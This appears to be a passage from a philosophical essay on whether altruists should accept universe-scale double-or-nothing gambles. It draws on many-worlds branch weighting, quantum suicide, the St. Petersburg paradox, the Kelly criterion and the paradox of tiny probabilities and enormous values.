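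Dai pointed out that if you refuse to allow such deals, you could end up choosing an option that none of your moral theories ranks above the alternative, which is very like violating ex ante Pareto. But acting on imaginary deals also seemed counterintuitive, and Dai had doubts about the decision theory behind it, under which you follow the plan that would have been best to adopt before you learned your situation. *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a 2018 post, returns to the argument and acknowledges that a total utilitarian may not accept it.

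An altruist who wants to hold the inhabitants to an agreement they never made should therefore be willing to keep Tom's side of it and leave our universe's resources to people who care less about its future, which few altruists would do.

When the prize is a new population, the inhabitants are in much the same position as Dai's delegates. Behind a veil of ignorance that covers everyone who could exist, they would have agreed to gamble. They then learned that they already exist, which raises the value of playing safe from 0.5 to 1. Someone who always follows the plan they would have made before learning this must disregard it and gamble, but most people would consider it an excellent reason to refuse.

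### Whether an imaginary agreement binds anyone

Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, when I didn't know what it was worth, and on Tuesday I learn that it is valuable. I don't have to sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have on Monday. A universe's inhabitants can make the same objection to a gamble they would have accepted only when they didn't know whether they would exist.

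Defenders of the veil can answer that they meant it as a way of finding out which arrangements are fair, by preventing people from favouring themselves, and not as a substitute for a promise. That is a good reason to ignore someone who supports a tax only because they know they won't have to pay it. It's harder to see why wanting to stay alive is the same kind of favouritism, especially when the people who would benefit from the gamble don't exist and will miss nothing without it.

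We sometimes act on what a person would have agreed to. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably have wanted the operation, because the patient can't be asked and waiting could be fatal. But if the patient is awake and refuses, the surgeon can't operate just because the patient would have agreed before knowing who they were. Like the awake patient, the inhabitants of a universe can answer for themselves, so an altruist who wants their agreement can ask for it.

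## When the other universes are branches of our own

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a gamble settled by a quantum event divides the present universe into branches, some of which flourish while others end. The winners and losers all descend from the same people, so an altruist could ask those people beforehand whether they accept the gamble. If the other universes are not branches of our own, an altruist can still ask the people of one universe, but the losers in the others are strangers to them.

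Branching also makes two of the argument's premises easier to accept. Whoever starts the gamble causes both outcomes, so even a causal decision theorist has to consider all the resulting branches. As Tomasik noted, a single quantum toss produces winners and losers in fixed proportions, so a planner who is cautious about the total doesn't need a million independent tosses. But this works only for physical chance, not for ignorance about a mathematical fact.

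### Weighing branches instead of counting them

In quantum mechanics, each possible result of an event has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of observing that result. Physicists call this the Born rule, and experiments confirm it very well. If every result happens in some branch, though, the squared amplitude can't be the chance that the result happens at all. Supporters of many worlds call the squared amplitude the branch's weight. If success and failure in the example gamble have amplitudes of about 0.775 and 0.632, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The weights still add up to 1 however often the branches divide.

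Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, argues that rational people in a branching world must maximize expected utility, using the weights of branches in place of probabilities. Suppose an event has two results with equal amplitudes, and you can bet on either one for the same reward. If you destroy the record of which result occurred, both bets leave the world in the same physical state, so you have no reason to prefer either. If the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, a further measurement can divide the larger branch in two, leaving three branches of equal weight. Wallace's proof assumes, among other things, that people don't care about extra branching that leaves their rewards unchanged, and that their preferences stay consistent over time.

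Wallace objects that counting every branch equally would let an irrelevant measurement change the value of a bet, though equal counting might seem fairer because the people in each branch are equally real. Under equal counting, a reward that arrives in one branch out of two is worth half its full value. If the winner then makes another measurement, the reward is in two branches out of three and is worth two-thirds, although nobody has gained anything.

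The example gamble has the same problem. With one winning branch and one losing branch, the average value per branch is 1, no better than playing safe. A further measurement by the winners raises the average to 1.33. If an instrument left running in the ruined branch makes the measurement instead, the average falls to 0.67. When the branches are weighted, the gamble is worth 1.2 in all three cases.

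Wallace also argues that there is no definite number of branches, because the number depends on how finely we describe the world and branching is continuous. Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, defends a form of branch counting and disputes the argument that vagueness about the number makes it incoherent. But his rule conflicts with the Born rule, which he considers a problem for the many-worlds interpretation. An altruist who accepts his view therefore has less reason to believe that the branches exist.

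Counting branches would also make later events matter more, because they would happen in more branches. *Ethics in Many Worlds*, a forum post, imagines that each world becomes ten every day, and compares a five-hour spa visit today with a two-hour visit in ten days. The later visit would provide 20 billion hours of enjoyment across ten billion worlds. The post takes this possibility seriously, but reports that a philosopher of physics thought the conclusion probably depends on counting branches. If branches are instead weighted, and their total weight stays constant, an hour enjoyed in all of them later is worth the same as an hour now.

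### The legless twin

The philosopher Huw Price doubts that branch weights can guide decisions as probabilities do. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) imagines losing his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to make a reversed copy of his left leg and attach it, and he is willing to accept a small risk that the operation will go wrong. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, remove the copy's good leg and give it to him. His twin will wake up legless in another ward, where someone will hand him the consent form.

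Price is much less happy with this arrangement, even if the other ward is in a branch with very low weight. We can give little weight to an unlikely victim in a single world because he probably won't exist, but in a branching world he certainly will, and his suffering "is real pain, despite its weight". Price therefore thinks choosing between branches is like deciding how to treat a group of people. One plausible rule for that is not to let anyone fall below a certain level merely to give others a modest benefit.

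Hilary Greaves suggested that the two kinds of choice differ because, in a branching world, everyone who gains or loses is a successor of the person choosing. Price replies that decision theory concerns what the chooser cares about now, which may have nothing to do with who the chooser will become. In any case, Greaves's suggestion doesn't help someone who gambles with a universe, because the toss also divides everyone else in it.

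Wallace answers that Price can get most of what he wants by changing the utilities but not the weights. If it seems terrible to create a successor who suffers, you can count the suffering as much worse and the benefit to the others as smaller. Wallace adds that he isn't inclined to do this himself.

This is easy to do for the example gamble. If the inhabitants count ruin as anything worse than −0.5 instead of 0, the gamble is worth less than 1 and they refuse. To refuse the same prize when ruin has a weight of only 1%, they would have to count ruin as worse than −98. At a weight of one in a million, the figure is about −1 million. To refuse no matter how small the weight, they would have to count ruin as infinitely bad. Wallace rules this out by assuming continuity, which means that a small enough change to an option never reverses a preference. He defends the assumption by arguing that no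 physical agent can make infinitely precise distinctions, but he also says the mathematics could be extended to allow infinite utilities.

His reply therefore gives the inhabitants more freedom than the altruist might like. The proof fixes how they combine their utilities, but they can still decide how bad it is to lose a branch. The proof also rules out Buchak's formula, because someone who squares the weights isn't maximizing expected utility and must reject at least one of Wallace's assumptions.

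Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, argues that even if branches have weights, a rational person need not use them to make decisions. His examples include a "Price-Rawlsian", who declines a deadly gamble unless the risk is zero, and a "future self elitist", who accepts it unless the chance of survival is zero. Neither seems sensible, but it is harder to show that either is inconsistent.

The altruist also needs the weights to matter morally. The forum discussion of *Ethics in Many Worlds* includes the physicist Lev Vaidman's remark that he feels the same however tiny his "measure of existence" might be. If a low-weight life feels just like any other, it may seem arbitrary to count it for less. One commenter replied that weight is a more general way of counting how much of an experience there is, not a property of the experience itself. This seems to be the altruist's best answer. A utilitarian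 likewise thinks there is less total pain when one person has a headache than when a thousand people do, even if each headache hurts just as much.

Price also describes a view that gives every outcome a claim on us without comparing the claims numerically. This avoids the trouble with counting branches, but it provides no reason to prefer ruin with a weight of 1% to ruin with a weight of 99%. He concedes that such alternatives are far from a complete decision policy.

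### Sharing one dose between two people

Even someone who accepts Wallace's weights might have to act differently in a branching world. In *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, Papineau and Rowe (2023) side with Wallace against Price but argue that branching can make a lottery fair in a way it otherwise wouldn't be.

In their example, Ann and Bill both have a painful disease that lasts a year. Ann suffers 6 units of pain a week and Bill suffers 4. Each week there is one dose of a drug that can free one of them from pain for that week. Giving Ann every dose would relieve 312 units of pain over the year. Giving her 60% of the doses and Bill 40% would relieve only 270.4, but most people would think it fairer. If the extra fairness is worth 100 units, sharing is better by 58.4 units.

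Suppose the disease lasts a single week and there is only one dose. Giving it to Ann relieves 6 units, and giving it to Bill relieves 4. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance relieves 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 units on average. Some philosophers think the lottery's fairness could make up for the missing 0.8. Papineau and Rowe disagree, provided that only one outcome will happen. If Ann wins, Bill gets no relief, and they think the chance he had is worth nothing in itself. Similarly, if you bet on a horse with a 90% chance of winning and it loses, you have gained nothing from having had that chance.

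In a branching world, a quantum lottery gives the drug to Ann's successor in branches with a weight of 60% and to Bill's successor in the rest. Both then have successors who really get relief, much as both would if they shared the doses over a year. Papineau and Rowe conclude that this fairness is real and can outweigh the loss of 0.8 units, though they don't claim it always will.

The argument assumes that chances have no value of their own. Diamond's objection to Harsanyi rests on the opposite intuition, that giving someone a fair chance is itself a way of treating them fairly. Anyone who shares this intuition can favour the lottery even in a single world, so branching makes less difference to them.

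For the example gamble, the same reasoning works against the altruist. Ann and Bill can't both have the drug in one world, so the lottery spreads the benefit more evenly by letting them share it across branches. But the inhabitants of a universe can already all keep 1 by playing safe. Gambling makes that equal distribution unequal, because successors with 60% of the weight get 2 and those with the other 40% really lose everything.

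### When caution becomes a concern for equality

The physicist Sean Carroll, who favours the many-worlds interpretation, has discussed on his podcast, *Mindscape*, how it changes decisions about risk. If all the outcomes happen, someone who dislikes risk has to decide how much they dislike inequality between their successors in different branches.

In an episode with Buchak, Carroll chose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. He took the gamble, and Buchak told him that most people prefer the certain million. If there were only one world, he would very probably win at least $1 million, but if the universe branches and a quantum event settled the gamble, his choice would certainly leave some of his successors with nothing.

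Branching has opposite effects on two cautious planners from earlier sections. The planner who scores a total by its square root refuses the example gamble in a single universe, because the total might be 0. In a branching universe, the total weighted by branch is certain to be 1.2, so this planner accepts.

The egalitarian planner accepted the gamble for a single universe when the prize went to its own people, because they would all win or all lose. With branching, some people win and others lose even when only one universe gambles, so the planner has to use the lower figures for a million universes. If people's final results make up nine-tenths of their scores, the planner now refuses, although nobody's odds have changed.

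People who square probabilities still value the gamble at 0.72, but they now have to justify this by saying that their worst-off successors deserve extra consideration. They can no longer say they are guarding against a bad result that might happen, because if they gamble, it will happen in some branch.

Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, argues that branching may make little difference to what we should do. David Pearce thinks that people who believe in many worlds should drive "ultracautiously" to minimize the number of branches in which they injure anyone. Vinding replies that too much caution also does harm, for example by making people less effective at preventing suffering. He thinks we should minimize expected suffering whether there is one world or many, and this leads to the same choices if the probabilities of outcomes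 in one world match the weights of the branches in many.

Vinding also points out that a large enough universe already contains people like us who meet every possible fate. If that doesn't change how you drive, it's unclear why branching should. He also doubts that branching adds new people. On one interpretation, the worlds existed from the start and only stop being alike. He acknowledges that a wish to preserve common sense may bias his conclusions.

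His main argument works for anyone who ranks options by expected value. A risk-neutral altruist values the gamble at 1.2 with or without branches, so branching doesn't affect their choice. The argument doesn't work for an egalitarian, who cares whether the losers actually exist as well as how likely losing is. But his point about the size of the universe applies to egalitarians too. If they already believe that a million distant universes are taking the same gamble, they have counted the inequality, and branching gives them no further reason to refuse.

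### Ignoring the branches where everyone dies

People sometimes use many worlds to defend a much more reckless attitude. In the quantum suicide thought experiment, a quantum event determines whether a gun kills you instantly. You will survive in some branch and can't experience the others, so some people conclude that you should expect to survive. Someone who accepted this and cared only about their own experience might take the gamble for a small prize.

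*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports that Papineau distinguished two assumptions behind this disagreement. The first is that rational people should consider only their living successors. The second is that they should consider all future branches, including those in which they have no successor. Papineau prefers the second because it fits how we ordinarily think about death.

The two assumptions lead to very different decisions about the example gamble. If we count only survivors, everyone who remains has 2, so gambling beats playing safe whatever the odds, even if success has a weight of 1%. An altruist who counts every branch values the 1% gamble at 0.02 and refuses it. The altruist accepts the original gamble because its gains are larger than its losses, including the losses in branches where nobody survives.

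*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends quantum suicide reasoning, but only for the value people get from their own experiences. It accepts that someone who wants to survive for their family's sake should consider the branches in which the family is bereaved. Accepting this reasoning about one's own death therefore doesn't justify applying it to everyone else's. The loss of a universe leaves nobody bereaved, but an altruist still objects to the lost lives themselves.

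In the paper's own thought experiment, a whole society comes to depend on a new kind of fusion reactor, then discovers that the reactors should be creating bubbles of "true vacuum", which expand at the speed of light and destroy everything they reach. Its members calculate that they should have died long ago. They conclude that the reactors are destroying them in nearly all branches and that they are among the rare survivors. At first many are terrified, but life seems safe and shutting down the reactors would cause famine and war, so they gradually stop worrying. The paper takes their calm as a reason to think that quantum suicide reasoning better reflects what people care about.

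That seems a weak reason. Only people who happened to survive could grow calm, and the paper acknowledges that nearly all the others are dead and have no preferences. Asking only the miners who came home wouldn't show that a mine was safe. Even if the people in each surviving branch feel safe, an altruist would want to shut the reactors down because they destroy almost all the weight of the future.

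Wallace rejects quantum suicide reasoning but doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against it. He suggests that if being unable to experience death were a reason not to expect it, we shouldn't expect to die even if there were only one world. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* answers that a successor carries on only in a branching world. It also argues that Wallace's proof can't settle the matter, because people have to decide whether their own non-existence counts as an outcome before they can assign it a utility.

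### Whether a survivor makes up for a death

When people in separate universes take a gamble, those in a universe where it fails gain nothing from its success elsewhere. Branching seems to offer a reply to this objection, since everyone who dies in one branch has a counterpart in another who remembers the same childhood and made the same choice.

Whether this helps depends partly on what it takes for a person to survive. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the links of memory and character between a person now and someone later. On his view, every successor with those links has an equal claim to continue the person's life, so someone who loses one of two future successors hasn't lost everything that matters. David Lewis held that there were two people all along, exactly alike until the toss, and that each has only one future. If he was right, the loser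 gets no more from the winner than from a stranger in a distant universe.

Carroll sympathizes with Parfit but denies that one successor's gains make up for another's losses. In his example, you lose a dollar on a fifty-fifty bet and know that another version of you has won a million. That version's win gives you little reason to be happy, because after the branching you are two different people. The same would be true in Tim Maudlin's example of a student who wants to study both physics and history full time and uses a quantum coin to send one successor to each. Each successor still misses one of the subjects.

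That seems right about anyone who lives long enough to know that they have lost. If ruin takes a week, the people in the losing branch spend that week facing death, and the winners can do nothing for them. If ruin comes at the moment of branching, no one separate from the winners ever exists to have a complaint. The people who existed before the toss can still object that 40% of their future, by weight, will be missing.

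The losers' own agreement could answer that objection better than anything the winners do afterwards. A person who accepts the gamble for a chance to double their own life accepts it for all their successors, so no successor can say that a stranger made the decision. This answer has limits, because Price's twin, who wakes up without legs, may not think that the signature on the form settles the matter. But the agreement was still a real one, unlike the hypothetical agreement people would make behind a veil of ignorance.

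If the prize is a new population, the inhabitants' successors gain nothing even in the winning branches, so each inhabitant still goes from 1 to 0.6. If the inhabitants refuse the gamble, an altruist who takes it anyway can't defend the decision by pointing to the survivors, because they refused too.

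## What happens when the gamble is repeated

A universe that wins the gamble could face the same gamble again. In 2022, Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing the 51% game, double or nothing, and how likely it was that anything would be left. "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" he asked. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence", according to Conversations with Tyler.

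According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), the judge's remark about a coin flip at Bankman-Fried's sentencing drew on an account by Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm. A prosecutor told the court that if Bankman-Fried thought the mathematics justified his conduct, "he would do it again". In Cowen's game, expected value always justifies another round, because each round multiplies it by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, however many rounds came before.

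### Double or nothing in a million universes

Suppose a million universes each start with 1 and stake everything they have in every round, with independent tosses.

| Rounds | Average number of survivors | Value of each survivor | Expected total | Chance of ending below 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510,000 | 2 | 1.02 million | practically zero |
| 10 | 1,190 | 1,024 | 1.22 million | less than 1 in a billion |
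| 15 | 41 | 32,768 | 1.35 million | about 4% |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 million | about 24% |
| 30 | 0.0017 | about 1.07 billion | 1.81 million | 99.8% |

Over the first ten rounds, the multiverse loses 99.9% of its universes for a gain of 22%, but the total remains almost free of risk. By round 20, the total depends on one or two universes, and the 24% is the chance that none is left. Zhao's argument for ignoring risk no longer applies at that point, because it requires that no single gamble dominate the total.

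Adding universes helps little. Each extra round requires about 1.96 times as many universes to leave the same average number of survivors. A million universes last about 20 rounds before the average number of survivors falls below one, and a trillion last about 41. Even 10^80 universes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, last only about 273. The example gamble has better odds, but a million universes taking it repeatedly last only 27 rounds.

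Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, found the same pattern in a standard model of stock prices and populations, where random ups and downs are proportional to size. The expected value can grow while a typical single case shrinks. The average of many separate cases follows the expected value at first, but only for a time that grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of cases. After that, the average of any finite number of cases shrinks too.

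The trouble arises because each survivor stakes all its winnings on one toss. Suppose instead that a win creates a second universe, and each of the two then makes its own toss. The expected total after 20 rounds is still 1.49 million, but the standard deviation is only about 6,000. Even if the tosses continue forever, a million starting universes are practically certain to leave descendants. A single starting universe has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.49/0.51).

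Bankman-Fried had assumed something close to this when he put the two Earths in noninteracting universes. If they couldn't affect each other, no later toss on the first Earth could destroy the second. Cowen's follow-up depends on a losing toss destroying everything won so far, so it applies better to a universe that doubles its own value than to one that creates other universes it can't affect.

### The St. Petersburg paradox

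The paradox Cowen mentioned is older and slightly different. In the usual version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and you win $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses, n, adds 1/2ⁿ × $2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Yet you have a 75% chance of winning at most $4, and hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play.

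Nicolaus Bernoulli described a dice version of the St. Petersburg game in 1713, according to *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1728, Gabriel Cramér suggested that twenty million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than ten million, which makes the game's value finite. He added that valuing money by its square root would also work. On that scale, a game that pays 1, 2, 4 coins and so on is worth as much as about 2.9 coins for certain. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic scale in 1738.

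A player who never stops playing Cowen's game ends up with nothing, while a St. Petersburg player always wins something. But the expected value of both games depends on rare, enormous prizes. After 20 rounds of Cowen's game, all of the expected value comes from the one universe in about 700,000 where the player has won every round.

Larger prizes bring the problem back even for someone who scores value by its square root, as Cramér did. This person refuses to play double or nothing at 51% with a lone universe. But if each win quadruples the universe's value, each round multiplies the expected score by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, and this person faces the same temptation as Bankman-Fried. Someone who squares probabilities does too, since 0.51² × 4 is about 1.04. Either could plan a long series of gambles that almost certainly ends in ruin.

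Another old solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon set the limit at about 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 disregards a chance that small of dying within a day. People who applied his rule to their own universe would see no value in a plan to play 14 rounds, since its chance of surviving them is about 1 in 12,400. An altruist thinking about a million universes can't ignore that chance, because some of them would almost certainly survive. About 80 would, and together they would be worth about 1.32 million.

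### Betting a fraction

Gamblers who want to avoid ruin usually don't stake everything. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. According to *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*, his rule for double or nothing is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of your wealth, where p is the probability of winning. That is 2% of your wealth when p is 51%, and 20% when p is 60%.

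Constantin shows where the rule comes from. If each bet multiplies your wealth by some factor X, your wealth after n bets is

Wₙ = W₀ × X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the average of log X over many independent bets approaches its expected value, so your long-run growth rate depends on the expected logarithm of X. If you stake a fraction f each time, that is

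p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. Peters likewise interprets Bernoulli's logarithm as a rate of growth over time.

With a 51% chance of winning each bet, Kelly's rule makes wealth grow by only about 0.02% per bet, so doubling it typically takes about 3,500 bets. Staking everything makes expected wealth grow by 2% per bet, but leaves only a 26% chance of having anything after two bets. Constantin argues that wanting long-run growth can justify caution about each bet, even if you value every dollar equally. She criticises Bankman-Fried for treating the rule as a matter of taste. He had written that he might stake about five times Kelly's amount on a long shot, but his example was a single bet, and he acknowledged that repeatedly staking much more than Kelly's amount would probably wipe him out.

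Staking everything has the higher expected value after any finite number of rounds because an unbroken winning streak has probability 0.51ⁿ and pays 2ⁿ. Its expected value is therefore 1.02ⁿ, which grows without limit as n increases. But a player who never stops is certain to lose eventually, so the endless game is worth nothing. Constantin attributes the higher expected value to endless winning streaks whose probability is zero, but one of her readers pointed out that an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an expected value. *A non logarithmic argument for Kelly* makes the related point that taking two limits in the opposite order turns Kelly's strategy into staking everything.

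In *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility*, Abram Demski denies that repetition alone is a reason to bet less. If the bets are independent, expected final wealth is starting wealth multiplied by the expected growth factor of each bet, so someone maximizing expected money should stake everything every time. Such a person "happily trades away the majority of worlds" for huge sums in the few where they keep winning. Demski thinks most people who find this crazy don't value money in proportion to its amount, so they should object even to a single all-or-nothing bet.

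That argument seems right, and it is awkward for an altruist who would take the gamble once but not repeatedly. In a multiverse, Demski's phrase becomes literally true, because the worlds traded away are full of people.

Kelly's rule is of little practical help to the inhabitants of one universe, because they can't stake just 2% of it on a gamble that destroys all of it if they lose. A planner for many universes could instead maximize the expected logarithm of their total value. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so this planner would always keep at least one universe out of the gamble, however small the chance of losing all the others.

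### Stopping early or waiting for better odds

An altruist could promise to stop after a fixed number of rounds. Ten rounds would almost certainly leave a million universes better off in total. But whatever number the altruist chooses, playing one more round has a higher expected value than stopping, so risk neutrality gives no reason to keep the promise.

A cautious planner limits the number of rounds. If the square-root planner must commit all million universes to the same number of rounds, the best number is 17. The planner would accept 20 rounds over none, but would refuse 21. A planner who squares probabilities does best with about 14 rounds and refuses 19. These planners can defend a limited version of the gamble, though stopping at round 14 still means losing all but about 80 of the million universes.

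Better odds also seem to help, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that they help very little. In its story, you are dying and have a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each swap looks favorable. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket would give you 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

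If a million universes took gambles at those odds, they would last about 13,800 rounds instead of 20. To make survival likely over an unlimited number of rounds, the risk per round has to shrink fast enough. If the chance of ruin is 10% in the first round and halves each time, about 81% of universes survive forever. But an altruist who insists on keeping long-run survival likely must eventually turn down a tenfold gain because of a tiny risk.

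Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of risky choice has at least one of three implausible implications. On a timid theory, you may sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large increase in a prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of getting it. On a reckless theory, you should give up any sure good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something big enough. If a theory is neither timid nor reckless, then A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

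A risk-neutral altruist who puts no limit on value is reckless in this sense. So is a follower of Buchak who puts no limit on value, because a large enough prize can outweigh any reduction in the weight they give its probability. Someone could therefore refuse the example gamble out of caution and still be reckless about larger prizes.

### Limits on value

The simplest way to be timid is to put a limit on how valuable anything can be. Suppose no universe can be worth more than 1,000. After nine wins a universe is worth 512, and a tenth win could raise it only to 1,000. A 51% chance of 1,000 is worth 510, so even a risk-neutral altruist stops. About 2,300 of the million universes would be left, with a total value of about 1.2 million, so the limit prevents total ruin but still allows almost every universe to be lost.

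The value of some goods plausibly has a limit. If near-duplicate lives add less and less value, as in MacAskill's theory, making more of them might eventually add hardly anything. But Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of good lives has a limit, and they doubt even more that adding suffering eventually stops making things worse.

They also describe a chain of choices that is a problem for any timid theory. You start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Within that 10%, there is a fixed 1% chance that the rescue partly fails. Each step multiplies the number saved in a full rescue by ten and reduces the number saved in a partial failure by one. Every step seems clearly worthwhile. After 1,000 steps, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise save nobody. A timid theory may have to say that this is no better than where you started, so it must reject one of the steps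 or stop ranking options consistently.

If the limit applies to the multiverse as a whole, it also faces the Egyptology objection. Beckstead and Thomas think it would be absurd to say that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty hardly matters because wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago. If each universe has its own limit, our choices don't depend on what happens in other universes, but they could still depend on distant parts of our own.

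Some defenders of the gamble say that doubling a universe's value is harder than it sounds. The value of 1 already includes everything good that will ever happen there, so twice as many people or twice as much happiness today wouldn't come close to doubling it. An offer that doubled it might have to end ageing and nearly all suffering, and many people who would refuse a second Earth might consider accepting it. This is a good reason to distrust our first reaction to a single round. It also suggests that real offers would be rare.

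Multiverse-wide altruism gives less reason to play the twentieth round. By then, a winning universe would have to contain about a million times as much value as its original future held. If that future would already have used most of what physics allows, even one doubling might be impossible, and the game would never start. If it would have used very little, there could be room for 20 doublings. In principle, the 10^120 operations that our universe may support would allow nearly 400 doublings from a single operation, which is far more rounds than a million universes could survive.

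Cowen's question tests what risk neutrality recommends if the offers keep coming, whether or not anyone could make them. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that the St. Petersburg game was unrealistic, calling anyone who offered it a liar because no bank has unlimited money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that an unrealistic game can still test a theory, and that every prize in this one is finite.

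### If there are infinitely many universes

If there are infinitely many universes and their tosses are independent, infinitely many will survive any fixed number of rounds. About one universe in 840 survives ten rounds, and one in 593 million survives thirty. The survivors of thirty rounds would be much farther apart, but each would be worth over a billion times its starting value. By Wilkinson's method of comparing ever larger regions, where it applies, the multiverse is therefore certain to be better after thirty rounds than if everyone had played safe.

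The protection fails if nobody ever stops gambling. Each universe is then certain to lose eventually. If the universes can be numbered one, two, three and so on, it is also certain that none lasts forever, even though infinitely many survive after every round. An altruist in an infinite multiverse can therefore stop as late as they like, but must stop eventually.

### Empty skies

Cowen's exchange also prompted the suggestion that reasoning like Bankman-Fried's could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps advanced civilisations discover gambles with enormous prizes, decide that morality requires them to accept, and keep accepting them until one destroys them.

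Repeated gambles could remove most civilisations quickly, but they're a weak explanation for why we see no others. Nearly all civilisations would have to find such gambles, reason in the same way and never stop. A few cautious ones would be enough to leave signs astronomers could see. A lost gamble would also have to destroy the civilisation that took it without destroying its neighbours, or we wouldn't be here.

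The winners are also a difficulty, because if the prize is more life in the same universe, the rare civilisation that wins 20 times in a row has a million times as much life as it started with and should be easier to notice than those that never played. The prizes would be hidden from us only if they appeared in other universes. The simpler explanation that civilisations rarely arise needs none of these assumptions.
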